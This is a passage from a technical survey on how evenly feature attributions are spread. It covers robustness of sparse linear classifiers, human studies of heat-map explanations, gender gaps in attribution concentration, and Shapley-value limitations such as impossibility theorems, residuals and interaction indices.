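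Concentration helps here because the first feature is stronger than the others. Under a shift of 1.5, it still contributes 1.5 to the even classifier's score, while each of the other three contributes −0.5, so dropping them removes three ways to lower the score. If the input were (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), the even classifier would still score 6, but a classifier using only the first feature would need a weight of 4 to match it. Concentration would then bring no benefit under a shift, since both classifiers would fail at 1.5. The concentrated classifier would also fail at a total change of 1.5, while the even one would fail at 6.

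*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the best linear classifier for two classes that differ in their means, when every feature can be shifted by up to $\varepsilon$. The classifier's weights come from soft-thresholding the means, which moves each one towards zero by $\varepsilon$ and sets it to zero if its size is less than $\varepsilon$. Means of (3, 1, 1, 1) become (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and (1.5, 0, 0, 0) for $\varepsilon = 1.5$. The weights become less even as $\varepsilon$ grows, with their Gini index rising from 0.25 at $\varepsilon = 0$ to 0.375 and then 0.75.

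A third kind of attack limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered inputs. The largest possible drop is then proportional to the square root of the sum of squared weights. This is 2 for both classifiers, so they are equally robust. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) likewise relates sparsity in linear classifiers to robustness against shifts of every feature, but finds no apparent relationship for attacks limited by Euclidean distance.

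Sparsity in the data, instead of the weights, can also help against small shifts. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) make the input sparse before it reaches a linear classifier, and report that this reduces the effect of such shifts on MNIST digits.

### Tests of the argument on spam, PDF files and digits

Demontis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training in their paper on security and sparsity. Penalizing the largest weight helps defend against an attacker with a limited total change, while penalizing the sum of absolute weights helps defend against one who can change every feature slightly. They trained SVMs with different penalties to detect spam and malicious PDF files. When the attacker changed only a few features, the SVM trained with a penalty on the largest weight lost performance most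 slowly.

They also altered a handwritten 9 so that each SVM would classify it as an 8. The SVM with a penalty on the largest weight was more secure when the limit was on total change, while the standard SVM was more secure when the limit was on Euclidean distance. This is a single image, but the order reversed as the theory predicts.

The PDF test also produced a counterexample to evenness as a measure of security. An SVM that combined penalties on the largest weight and on the sum of absolute weights resisted the attack better than the standard SVM, although its weights were less even by $\mathcal{E}_2$. Demontis and colleagues point out that the attacker could only increase feature values, whereas the evenness score is based on the assumption that any change is possible. An attacker who can only increase values can lower the classifier's score only through features with negative weights,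 so a large positive weight makes the classifier look vulnerable without helping the attacker.

Gradient times input has the same problem for malware, because it assigns zero to every feature an attacker can add. An attacker could therefore have very different options for changing two apps with identical attributions.

### How far the argument carries to deep networks

For a very small change $\delta$, almost any smooth model behaves like a linear one:

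$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a neural network, the gradient with respect to the input takes the place of a linear model's weights. Shifting every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ can lower the output by up to about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values, so keeping that sum small helps reduce the adversarial training loss. L1 regularization penalizes the network's internal weights, most of which aren't tied to a single pixel. This may be why it had so little effect on attributions for images.

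However, a gradient can have a small sum without being concentrated. A model with the perfectly even gradient (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is less sensitive to both attacks than one with the fully concentrated gradient (1, 0, 0, 0), because its gradient is smaller overall. Evenness scores discard overall size, so they don't reflect this difference. They also don't account for how far the output is from the decision threshold.

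The approximation also fails for larger changes, because the gradient can be different at the altered input. Adding a feature to an app changes that feature's value from 0 to 1, the largest change possible. This may help explain why the plain gradient was such a poor guide to the RBF SVM's robustness. Integrated Gradients uses gradients at more points, but only between the baseline and the original input, so it doesn't cover the attacker's path from the original input to the altered one either.

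Neither of the two main studies directly tests whether evenness predicts robustness in a deep network. Melis and colleagues use an SVM as their nonlinear model and limit their claim to attacks that change a few binary features. Chalasani and colleagues use deep networks in their image experiments, but they show how adversarial training affects attributions, not whether a concentrated map identifies a robust model. If the argument for linear models also holds for deep networks, a network trained against faint noise across a whole image could gain little protection against an attacker who completely changes a few pixels.

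## Do people prefer concentrated explanations and understand them better?

The case for concentrated explanations is a claim about readers, so testing it requires experiments with people. Researchers have asked people to rate explanations, use them to answer questions, and mark the parts of an input they would give as reasons. These methods can give different results, since someone may like a heat map but learn nothing about the model from it.

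| Measure | What participants do | What evenness might predict |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Rate an explanation | Higher ratings for concentrated explanations, if people dislike clutter |
| Performance | Predict the model's output or spot its mistakes | Faster or better answers, if there is less to read and the explanation is faithful |
| Marked reasons | Mark words or regions that justify an answer | How much they mark, but not which parts |

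### Ratings of heat maps

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected 633,000 ratings for a benchmark called PASTA. Their 24 annotators, all in India and aged 19 to 37, rated 21,100 explanations of image classifiers on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the 20 explanation methods produced heat maps, and the others listed concepts such as "wheel" or "beak".

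Five annotators answered six questions about each explanation. The questions covered trust, whether the explanation was easy to understand, whether it matched how the annotator would explain the prediction, whether people from different backgrounds would understand it, and how much it changed when the image changed. The totals imply that each annotator rated about 4,400 explanations, but the paper reports 147.

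Kazmierczak and colleagues then correlated the ratings with computed metrics for the heat maps. The table gives Pearson correlations for two of the questions.

| Metric | Matches my own explanation | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | −0.137 | −0.080 |
| Largest change in the map after adding noise to the image | −0.262 | −0.164 |
| Faithfulness, tested with black patches | 0.111 | 0.079 |
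| Faithfulness, tested with ROAD | 0.029 | 0.035 |

The Gini index has a slightly negative correlation with the ratings in the last column, whereas the correlation would be positive if people found concentrated maps easier to understand. The index accounts for only about 0.6% of the variation in those ratings. Stability under noise tracked the ratings better than the Gini index or either faithfulness test, but its correlations were also weak.

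Kazmierczak and colleagues write that none of these metrics correlates significantly with the ratings, but the p-value for the correlation of −0.080 is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. With roughly 17,000 maps, almost any correlation is statistically significant, so its size is more informative than its p-value. The p-value is also calculated as if the maps were independent, although the same 24 people rated all of them.

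Pooling maps from many methods could hide a preference for concentration. Suppose one method's maps have Gini indices of 0.5 and 0.6 and ratings of 4 and 4.5, while another's have indices of 0.8 and 0.9 and ratings of 2 and 2.5. Within each method, people prefer the more concentrated map, but the pooled correlation between Gini index and rating is negative because people dislike the second method for a reason other than concentration.

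The annotators did value simplicity in principle. When 15 of them ranked the qualities of a good explanation, they placed trustworthiness and complexity (whether an explanation is both simple and informative) near the top. But what they consider a simple heat map may have little to do with the Gini index of its pixels. A map that covers a whole dog evenly is less concentrated than one that highlights a few scattered points on its fur, but it makes the dog easier to recognize.

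Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a network, the PASTA-score, to predict the ratings. Its best rank correlation with the ratings was 0.50 for how well an explanation matched the annotator's own and 0.25 for how easy it was to understand. Annotators also agreed least about ease of understanding.

Large heat maps tend to get higher PASTA-scores, which fits the negative correlations with the Gini index. Kazmierczak and colleagues used the score to adjust RISE, a method that builds a heat map by covering random parts of an image and tracking the model's output. When they optimized only for the PASTA-score, the maps highlighted some areas with no apparent justification and left out others. They warn that an explainer built this way would not reflect what the model does.

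### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

Early experiments on how well people perform with explanations used rules and small linear models, whose length is easy to control. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of logical rules and asked them to work out the answer, check a suggested answer, or say whether changing the input would change the answer. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and the repetition of terms. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did. An evenness score does not reflect this difference because it treats familiar and obscure features alike.

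*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing concentration. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Only some participants could see the model's weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output.

However, participants did not follow that model's advice more closely. Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. So a display that helps someone predict a model's output can make its errors harder to catch. This result isn't evidence that using fewer features hides mistakes, because the harm came from showing the weights.

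People have performed poorly in tests that rely on heat maps. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 people used heat maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. The researchers knew the approximate ground truth because they had controlled the noise in the training data. Participants were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

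The experiment used 60 images and two attribution methods, one of them Integrated Gradients. Whenever one method's map conveyed the right concept, the other's did not. A reader who saw only one map could not have known whether it conveyed the right concept, however concentrated it was.

### Seeing a map and understanding it

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, divide the process of understanding an explanation into steps. Their model, called CUE, pairs each step with a property of the explanation:

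- Legibility is how clearly a reader can perceive the parts, such as the red and blue areas of a heat map.
- Readability is how easily the reader can process what they have perceived.
- Interpretability is how well the explanation supports conclusions about why the model produced its output.

Under this model, the number of features mostly affects readability. For example, Labarta and colleagues describe a decision tree with at most five layers as readable and one with more than 20 nested branches as overwhelming. Legibility depends more on contrast, spacing and form, so two displays of the same attributions can differ in legibility but have the same evenness scores.

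Color scales can cause this. If the largest attribution gets the strongest color and the rest are scaled in proportion, the loan applicant's savings appear at a third of full strength, and years in the job and missed payments at a sixth. In a much more concentrated vector, the smaller values would be almost invisible. A logarithmic color scale would make them visible without changing the Gini index.

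Labarta and colleagues tested color scales with 455 people recruited online, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment. Each participant saw 16 images with heat maps and judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct. Each participant's maps came from only one of three methods: LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered versions of an image. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, but their average confidence was 73%.

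According to the published recall and specificity, participants gave one of the two answers in about 70% of the cases where it was right and in 67% of the cases where it was wrong. Accuracy was low because the maps barely helped them tell these cases apart. Most participants said they had at least some experience with explainable AI. The task may also have been unsuitable, because seeing where a classifier found its evidence doesn't always reveal whether its prediction is correct.

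The choice of color scale had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants with visual impairments reported more effort and less confidence than the others, and the gaps were larger with Cividis, a scale designed for people with color vision deficiency, than with an ordinary blue-white-red scale. But the published statistics for Cividis are inconsistent. With all 455 participants, the reported gap in confidence would have a p-value below one in a million, but the table lists 0.0016, so this comparison probably used fewer responses than stated.

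Labarta and colleagues conclude that their results validate CUE because legibility affected effort and confidence, but both are reports of how the task felt. Accuracy was the only measure of whether participants understood the classifier, and it stayed near chance throughout, so the study can't show whether a more legible map improves understanding. Mesgari and colleagues' legibility claim for their spanning-tree score also remains untested.

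Ratings in the PASTA benchmark show a similar gap between clarity and agreement. Annotators gave explanations an average of 3.46 for being easy to understand but only 2.83 for matching their own explanations. A heat map can clearly highlight a region that the viewer considers irrelevant.

### The words people mark

Suppose a reader marks 5 of the 50 words in a post as the reasons it is hateful. If we treat the marks as attributions of 1 and the other words as 0, each marked word has a share of 0.2. The entropy is $\ln 5$, so the normalized entropy is

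$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 50} \approx 0.41,$$

and the Gini index is 0.90. A classifier with the same scores might appear to rely on the same evidence as the reader, but any five words with equal shares would produce them. If an attribution method picked five words at random, its scores would match the reader's exactly, yet there would be a 58% chance that it had picked none of the marked words.

Attributions can also be spread much more evenly than people's marks, even when the marked words all rank first. For example, if each marked word has an attribution of 1.01 and every other word has 1, the normalized entropy is almost exactly 1.

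A person's marks are also an imperfect standard for evenness. Marking is a yes-or-no choice, so all five words count equally even if one slur was decisive. If a method gave that slur 0.6 of the attribution and each of the other four words 0.1, the normalized entropy would fall to 0.31 even though the method had found exactly the words the person marked. When several people mark the same post, the entropy depends on how much they agree. If three readers each mark five words, the normalized entropy of their average is 0.41 if they choose the same words and 0.69 if they have none in common.

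*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) compares attributions with marked words in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Its main measure is the area under a precision-recall curve, with words ranked from highest to lowest attribution. At each point in the ranking, precision is the fraction of the words so far that are marked, and recall is the fraction of all the marked words that have appeared. The area is 1 if all the marked words come first. For a random ranking, it is roughly the fraction of words that are marked, or about 0.1 for the 50-word post. The measure uses only the order of the words, so it doesn't capture how evenly attribution is spread among them.

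Their second measure can, oddly, favor attributions that are more spread out. It selects every word whose attribution is at least the median for the post. The score is the number of words that are both selected and marked, divided by the number that are selected or marked. In a 50-word post, this cutoff selects at least 25 words, so the score against five marked words can't exceed 5/25 = 0.20. If an attribution exactly matches the marks, the median is zero, so all 50 words are selected and the score falls to 0.10. Small positive attributions on the irrelevant words could double that score.

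Talukdar and colleagues also trained classifiers to agree with the marks. One addition to the training taught the network to predict which words people had marked, and another discouraged it from encoding the group a post targets, such as women or refugees. The table gives the area under the curve for Integrated Gradients and the largest gap in average area between any two of the eight target groups.

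| Training | Agreement with marked words | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| With marked words | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| With target group hidden | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| With both | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Training on the marks mainly improved agreement, while hiding the target group mainly narrowed the gap. Some of the gaps are uncertain. The paper gives a gap of 0.08 for BERT, an older language model used for comparison, but BERT's best and worst groups score 0.58 and 0.47, a difference of 0.11.

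Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge that better agreement with human marks doesn't mean an attribution is more faithful. The marks show why people found a post hateful, but a classifier can label the same post hateful based on other words, just as an image classifier can use pixels outside a marked region.

### Differences in concentration between men and women

If concentrated explanations are easier to read, a method that produces them more often for one group would serve that group better. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues tested for such differences in *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), using six attribution methods and five language models. They measured concentration with the Gini index and with a threshold count of tokens, which they call sparsity.

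The GECO dataset consists of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he", and the models had to identify the gender. The second dataset also has matched pairs, but the task is to detect stereotypes. The third, COMPAS, contains criminal records turned into short texts for predicting reoffending. The table shows how often scores for male and female inputs differed significantly over repeated runs. A difference is "considerable" if it is significant and at least a fifth of a standard deviation.

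| Data | Gini: significant | Gini: considerable | Sparsity: significant | Sparsity: considerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO | 70% | 53% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Stereotypes | 68% | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 38% | 57% | 27% |

Chance alone would make about 5% of runs significant, so the differences are real, but many are small. If two groups' scores follow bell curves whose means are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, a random input from the group with the higher mean outscores one from the other group only 56% of the time.

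The attribution method strongly influenced whether a gender gap appeared. For RoBERTa-large on GECO, the Gini index differed significantly between genders in all 20 runs with LIME and SHAP, but in only 5 of 40 runs with the four gradient-based methods. The models were the same, so a developer could find or miss the gap depending on the explanation software.

Dhaini and colleagues then trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone, to rule out bias from earlier training data. The Gini index still differed significantly in 100 of 120 runs. They conclude that attribution methods themselves can contribute to the disparities.

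A faithful method could produce the same result, though. A network could classify gender by detecting female words and defaulting to "male" when there are none. Its attributions for "She takes her to a hospital" would be concentrated on "she" and "her", while those for a sentence about a man would be more spread out because no single word is decisive. This difference would correctly reflect how the network works. Tokenization could also contribute to the difference if it splits one gendered word into more pieces than its counterpart.

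Whether these gaps harm anyone depends on whether a higher Gini index makes an explanation easier to understand, which has not been tested. Dhaini and colleagues assume it does when they interpret a gap as one group receiving more complex explanations. The PASTA ratings don't support this assumption for heat maps, but those results may not apply to text.

### When a short explanation misleads

Kazmierczak and colleagues support compact explanations by citing a 2001 paper by Nelson Cowan that puts short-term memory capacity at about four items. This limit favors a short list of features for tabular data, but it doesn't apply directly to pixels, since thousands of them can form one recognizable object.

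A short list can mislead if the model uses many features. The loan applicant's score of 8, however, comes mostly from income and savings, which account for 80% of the absolute attribution. Setting both to zero would reduce the score to 0 and change the decision, so naming these two features explains the approval fairly.

Suppose another lender's model adds up 20 features that contribute 0.4 points each, again giving a score of 8. Any two features account for only 10% of the attribution, and setting them to zero leaves a score of 7.2, well above the 5 needed for approval. An explanation naming only two would suggest they decided the outcome, but reversing it would require setting eight to zero. Listing all 20 would be accurate, but few applicants would read the whole list.

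Subhash and colleagues argue that the right length for an explanation depends on the reader. A rejected loan applicant needs a reasonably short list, and acting on the listed features should change the decision. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions may accept a longer list that includes some irrelevant features, because missing an important one would be worse. For the 20-feature lender, no short list contains enough features to change the decision, so the applicant's two requirements conflict.

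One compromise is to show a few features and state their share of the total, for example "these two features account for 10% of the attribution". Another is to combine related features into groups the reader already understands. Both are less misleading than presenting the top two features as the whole explanation.

Training a model to rely on fewer features, as Chalasani and colleagues do, is different from shortening the explanation of a model that relies on many. In the apartment experiment, the model used only two features, so its short explanation was complete. The result supports simpler models but provides little evidence about explanations that omit features the model uses. To test such explanations, researchers would have to keep the model and its attributions fixed, vary how many features participants see, and measure how well they predict the model's output and how often they catch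 its errors.

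## What does evenness miss about how a model decides?

Even a full list of feature attributions doesn't show how the model combines the features. A model that needs all of its features, one that needs only one of them, no matter which, and one that averages them can have identical attributions, and so identical evenness scores, but respond very differently when one feature changes.

### AND, OR and the average

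Suppose three lenders check the same three conditions: a steady job, enough savings and no missed payments. The first lender's model outputs 1 only if the applicant meets all three (AND), the second outputs 1 if the applicant meets at least one (OR), and the third outputs the fraction the applicant meets (the average). An applicant who meets all three gets a 1 from every lender. The baseline, an applicant who meets none, gets a 0 from every lender.

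With three features, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/3 to what a feature adds when no other feature is present, 1/6 to each of the two cases where one other is present, and 1/3 to the case where both are. Each feature therefore receives

$$\text{AND:} \quad \tfrac13 (0) + \tfrac16 (0) + \tfrac16 (0) + \tfrac13 (1) = \tfrac13,$$

$$\text{OR:} \quad \tfrac13 (1) + \tfrac16 (0) + \tfrac16 (0) + \tfrac13 (0) = \tfrac13,$$

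$$\text{Average:} \quad \tfrac13 \big(\tfrac13\big) + \tfrac16 \big(\tfrac13\big) + \tfrac16 \big(\tfrac13\big) + \tfrac13 \big(\tfrac13\big) = \tfrac13.$$

With $d$ features, adding a feature changes the output of AND only if it is added last, and the output of OR only if it is added first. Each happens in $1/d$ of the orders. In the average, each feature adds $1/d$ regardless of order. All three models therefore give every feature an attribution of $1/d$, and every evenness score takes its most even value.

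If the applicant then misses a payment, AND's output falls to 0, OR's stays at 1, and the average falls by $1/d$.

The same thing happens with any rule that depends only on how many features are on. Symmetry makes the Shapley values equal, and completeness makes them add up to the difference between the output with all features on and the output with all features off, so the outputs in between don't affect them. The table shows five such rules for three features.

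| Rule | None on | One on | Two on | All on | Each Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| At least two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Average | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Odd number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

This also limits the argument that evenness protects malware detectors. A detector that flags an app only when 100 suspicious features are all present has perfectly even attributions, but removing any one feature lets the app evade detection.

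Integrated Gradients gives the same result if we write AND as $x_1 x_2 x_3$ and OR as $1 - (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2)(1 - x_3)$. Along the path from the baseline, the derivatives are $\alpha^2$ and $(1 - \alpha)^2$, and both integrate to 1/3. Gradient times input distinguishes the models, giving (1, 1, 1) for AND, (0, 0, 0) for OR and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the average. But converting these to shares makes AND and the average identical again, and OR's shares are undefined because its attributions sum to zero.

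### Exclusive-or and a rule with two branches

Exclusive-or outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, the output is 0, the same as for the all-off baseline. A feature adds 1 if it arrives first and takes 1 away if it arrives second, so each Shapley value is

$$\tfrac12 (1 - 0) + \tfrac12 (0 - 1) = 0.$$

When both features are on, both attributions are zero. Each share is then 0/0, so the evenness score is undefined, although switching off either feature would change the output from 0 to 1. When only the first feature is on, the attributions are (1, 0), which is perfectly concentrated, although switching on the second feature would change the output.

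A model can also use different features for different people. Suppose a lender judges homeowners by their savings and renters by their income, and an applicant owns a home and has enough savings and income. The baseline is a renter with too little of each. The Shapley values are 0 for owning a home, 1/2 for savings and 1/2 for income. Income gets half the credit, even though the lender never uses it for a homeowner, because three of the six possible orders for adding the features add income while the applicant still counts as a renter. Owning a home gets no credit because it raises the output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in another.

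### Where the information disappears

Some of these losses occur when a method assigns each feature a single number, and others when a score reduces those numbers to one. Publishing the whole attribution vector can prevent only the second kind.

| What is lost | Example | Where the loss occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | AND and the average look alike | attribution vector |
| Redundancy | OR and the average look alike | attribution vector |
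| Thresholds inside the model | "at least two" and the average look alike | attribution vector |
| Conditional branches | homeowners and renters | attribution vector |
| Identity of the features | shuffling the attributions leaves the score unchanged | reduction to one number |
| Direction of the effects | a missed payment counts the same as a year in the job | reduction to one number |

Three of these entries need qualification. If we know the baseline's output, a complete attribution vector still shows how far a prediction is from the final cutoff. The loan applicant's attributions add up to 8 points, 3 above the cutoff, but we can't recover this from the shares. The signs in an attribution vector give directions only relative to the baseline, so they may not show how a small change to the current input would affect the output. Averaging over a dataset can further hide conditional branches,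 as it can for the model that returns the larger of two features.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can be used to infer how a model behaves near an input, such as whether raising an applicant's income would help. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

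The theorem concerns a person who must decide between two possible behaviors of the model as one feature varies within a small range. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the person recognizes each behavior correctly, in the worst case over all models that show it. For any decision rule that uses only the attributions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin already achieves equality, so using the attributions is not guaranteed to be better than guessing. The theorem also applies to decisions based on the evenness scores in the earlier examples, because those scores use only the attribution vector.

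Models that behave differently at an input can have the same attribution there. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. Completeness fixes the attribution at 1, whether the output rises steadily, reaches 1 by the halfway point and stays there, or climbs to 1.5 and comes back down to 1. At the input, the output is rising in the first case, flat in the second and falling in the third.

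The proof extends this idea to many features. For any behavior near the input and any attribution, it constructs a model that has both by adjusting the model's behavior farther away. The class of models must be rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, as neural networks usually are, and the baseline must reach outside the range near the input. A class of only linear models is not rich enough, and attributions can correctly identify how those models behave.

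The theorem concerns worst-case models, which training may never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether attributions could show whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output is sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

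They took a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would help, which makes the first task harder than it needs to be. In the linear loan model, an applicant with an income of 40 gets −1 for income when the baseline is the average income of 50, yet raising that income would still help. Dividing the attribution by the income minus the baseline, which is −10, would give a positive number and so the right answer. The sign problem may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since no value lies below the minimum. The theorem, however, holds for every way of reading the attributions.

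Another reply is that SHAP and Integrated Gradients account for the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. The attribution of 1 in the one-feature example is therefore correct for all three models. It is misleading only when someone uses it to predict the effect of a small change in the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend defining the task and then running the model on many nearby inputs. They give a formula for the number of runs needed to find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, if there is a limit $L$ on how steeply its output can change. With $n$ runs, a range of $\delta$ and a smallest change of interest $\varepsilon$, the test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

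$$1 - \Big( 1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta} \Big)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten features that vary together, a sensitivity above 90% takes an estimated 20,000 runs.

### Shapley residuals

Shapley values are appealing partly because they satisfy completeness and linearity, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that using these values to measure importance creates mathematical problems. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure part of what Shapley values leave out.

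They compare two models at the input (1, 1, 1):

$$f_1 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3, \qquad f_2 = x_1 + 2 x_2 x_3.$$

If the features are independent with a mean of zero, both models have Shapley values of (1, 1, 1). But a small increase in $x_2$ raises $f_2$ twice as much as the same increase in $x_1$ does, while the two increases have equal effects on $f_1$.

A Shapley residual measures how far a feature is from adding the same amount regardless of which others are present. The calculation has three steps:

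1. List how much the value $v$ changes each time feature $i$ joins a subset of the others, and enter zero for each time another feature joins.
2. Find the function $v_i$ on subsets whose own changes match this list most closely, in the least-squares sense. Its total change, from no features to all features, is the Shapley value of feature $i$.
3. Subtract the changes in $v_i$ from the list. What remains is the residual.

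All residuals are zero for $f_1$. For $f_2$, the residual of $x_1$ is zero and those of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are not. The residuals of $x_2$ and $x_3$ sum to zero, which shows that these two features interact only with each other.

When a rule has two features and both are on, the size (L2 norm) of each feature's residual is 0 for the average, 1/2 for AND and OR, and 1 for exclusive-or. The residual is therefore largest for exclusive-or, where both Shapley values are zero. Kumar and colleagues give a similar case, a college that admits applicants based on gender and department. Both Shapley values are 0 for a rejected woman, even though a man applying to the same department would be admitted.

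The size of the residual doesn't distinguish AND from OR, because their residuals are exact opposites and differ only in sign. The method also takes a lot of computation, because an exact calculation uses every subset of features. With 20 features, there are about a million subsets and ten million ways to add one feature to a subset.

If the missing features are drawn conditionally on the known ones, a residual can come from correlations in the data rather than an interaction in the model.

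### Features that logic counts as irrelevant

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang object that features irrelevant to a prediction can receive nonzero Shapley values. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take.

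Two features are enough to show this. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady income or no missed payments, and an applicant has a steady income and one missed payment. The income alone guarantees approval, so the missed payment is irrelevant. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the approval rate is 3/4 overall, 1 for those with a steady income and 1/2 for those with a missed payment. The Shapley values are

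$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12 \big( 1 - \tfrac34 \big) + \tfrac12 \big( 1 - \tfrac12 \big) = \tfrac38, \qquad \phi_{\text{missed}} = \tfrac12 \big( \tfrac12 - \tfrac34 \big) + \tfrac12 ( 1 - 1 ) = -\tfrac18.$$

The irrelevant feature has a quarter of the absolute attribution. If the baseline is a single applicant with neither a steady income nor a missed payment, the values become 1/2 and −1/2. Every evenness score then indicates that the two features are equally important, although one is enough to settle the decision.

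A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of 0. For the homeowner, owning a home is relevant because savings and home ownership together guarantee approval, but its Shapley value is 0.

These examples show that the two definitions of importance disagree, but not that either is wrong. Before we know the applicant's income, learning about the missed payment lowers the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1/2, and the Shapley value includes that effect. An abductive explanation only identifies feature values that together guarantee this applicant's result. The examples do refute the claim that a nonzero Shapley value proves the prediction needed the feature.

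Minimal sufficient sets show some of the structure that evenness misses. When all three features are on, OR has three sets of one feature each, "at least two" has three pairs, and AND has one set containing all three. But fixing the output of the average or the odd-number rule also takes all three features, so the sets don't distinguish these rules from AND.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* points out that finding one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction takes a number of checks proportional to the number of features, whereas exact Shapley values use every subset. A program can start with all features fixed, release them one at a time, and fix a feature again if releasing it could change the prediction. Each check may still be hard, because it must rule out a change in the prediction for every combination of the released features' values.

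Finding every minimal set can take much longer. A rule that needs at least 10 of 20 features has 184,756 minimal sets when all 20 are on. Effective complexity avoids this search by following one ranking and accepting a small expected error. If unknown features are equally likely to be on or off and the squared-error tolerance is 0.1, effective complexity is 1 for OR, 2 for the average and 3 for AND.

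### Interaction indices and meta-attributions

An interaction index gives numbers to pairs or larger groups of features. The Shapley-Taylor index for a pair starts from the difference between the effect of adding both features and the sum of their separate effects, and averages it over subsets $S$ of the others:

$$\psi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{2}{d \binom{d-1}{|S|}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S) \big].$$

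For three features, the weight is 2/3 when $S$ is empty and 1/3 when it contains the third feature. For AND, the bracket is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so each pair gets 1/3. For OR, it is −1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so each pair gets −2/3. The OR values are negative because the features are redundant, meaning that two together add less than the sum of what they add separately.

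The Möbius transform instead isolates the effect that appears only when a whole group is present, by subtracting the effects of all smaller groups within it. In the table, the values for pairs come from the Shapley-Taylor index, and the values for the group of three come from the Möbius transform.

| Rule | Each feature alone | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| At least two | 0 | 1/3 | −2 |
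| OR | 1 | −2/3 | 1 |
| Odd number | 1 | −2/3 | 4 |
| Average | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Interactions between pairs of features distinguish AND, OR and the average from one another, but they don't distinguish AND from "at least two" or OR from the odd-number rule. Distinguishing the rules in each of those cases requires the interaction among all three features.

The number of values grows quickly with the number of features. A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs of words, and a 224 × 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. The Möbius transform has $2^d$ terms for $d$ features, which is more than a million terms for just 20 features.

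Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, explain each attribution through interactions between pairs of features. They keep one feature, $i$, present and compute its attribution with different subsets of the other features masked. They then calculate a Shapley value for every other feature $j$, using the attribution of $i$ as the payoff. This value, called a meta-attribution, measures how much $j$ influences the attribution of $i$.

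The meta-attributions and the effect of the feature on its own add up to the original attribution. For the three lenders, the value of 1/3 breaks down as follows:

$$\text{AND: } 0 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac16, \qquad \text{OR: } 1 - \tfrac13 - \tfrac13, \qquad \text{Average: } \tfrac13 + 0 + 0.$$

Under AND, a feature gets credit only when the others are present, whereas under OR it would get full credit alone, but the credit is split when others are present.

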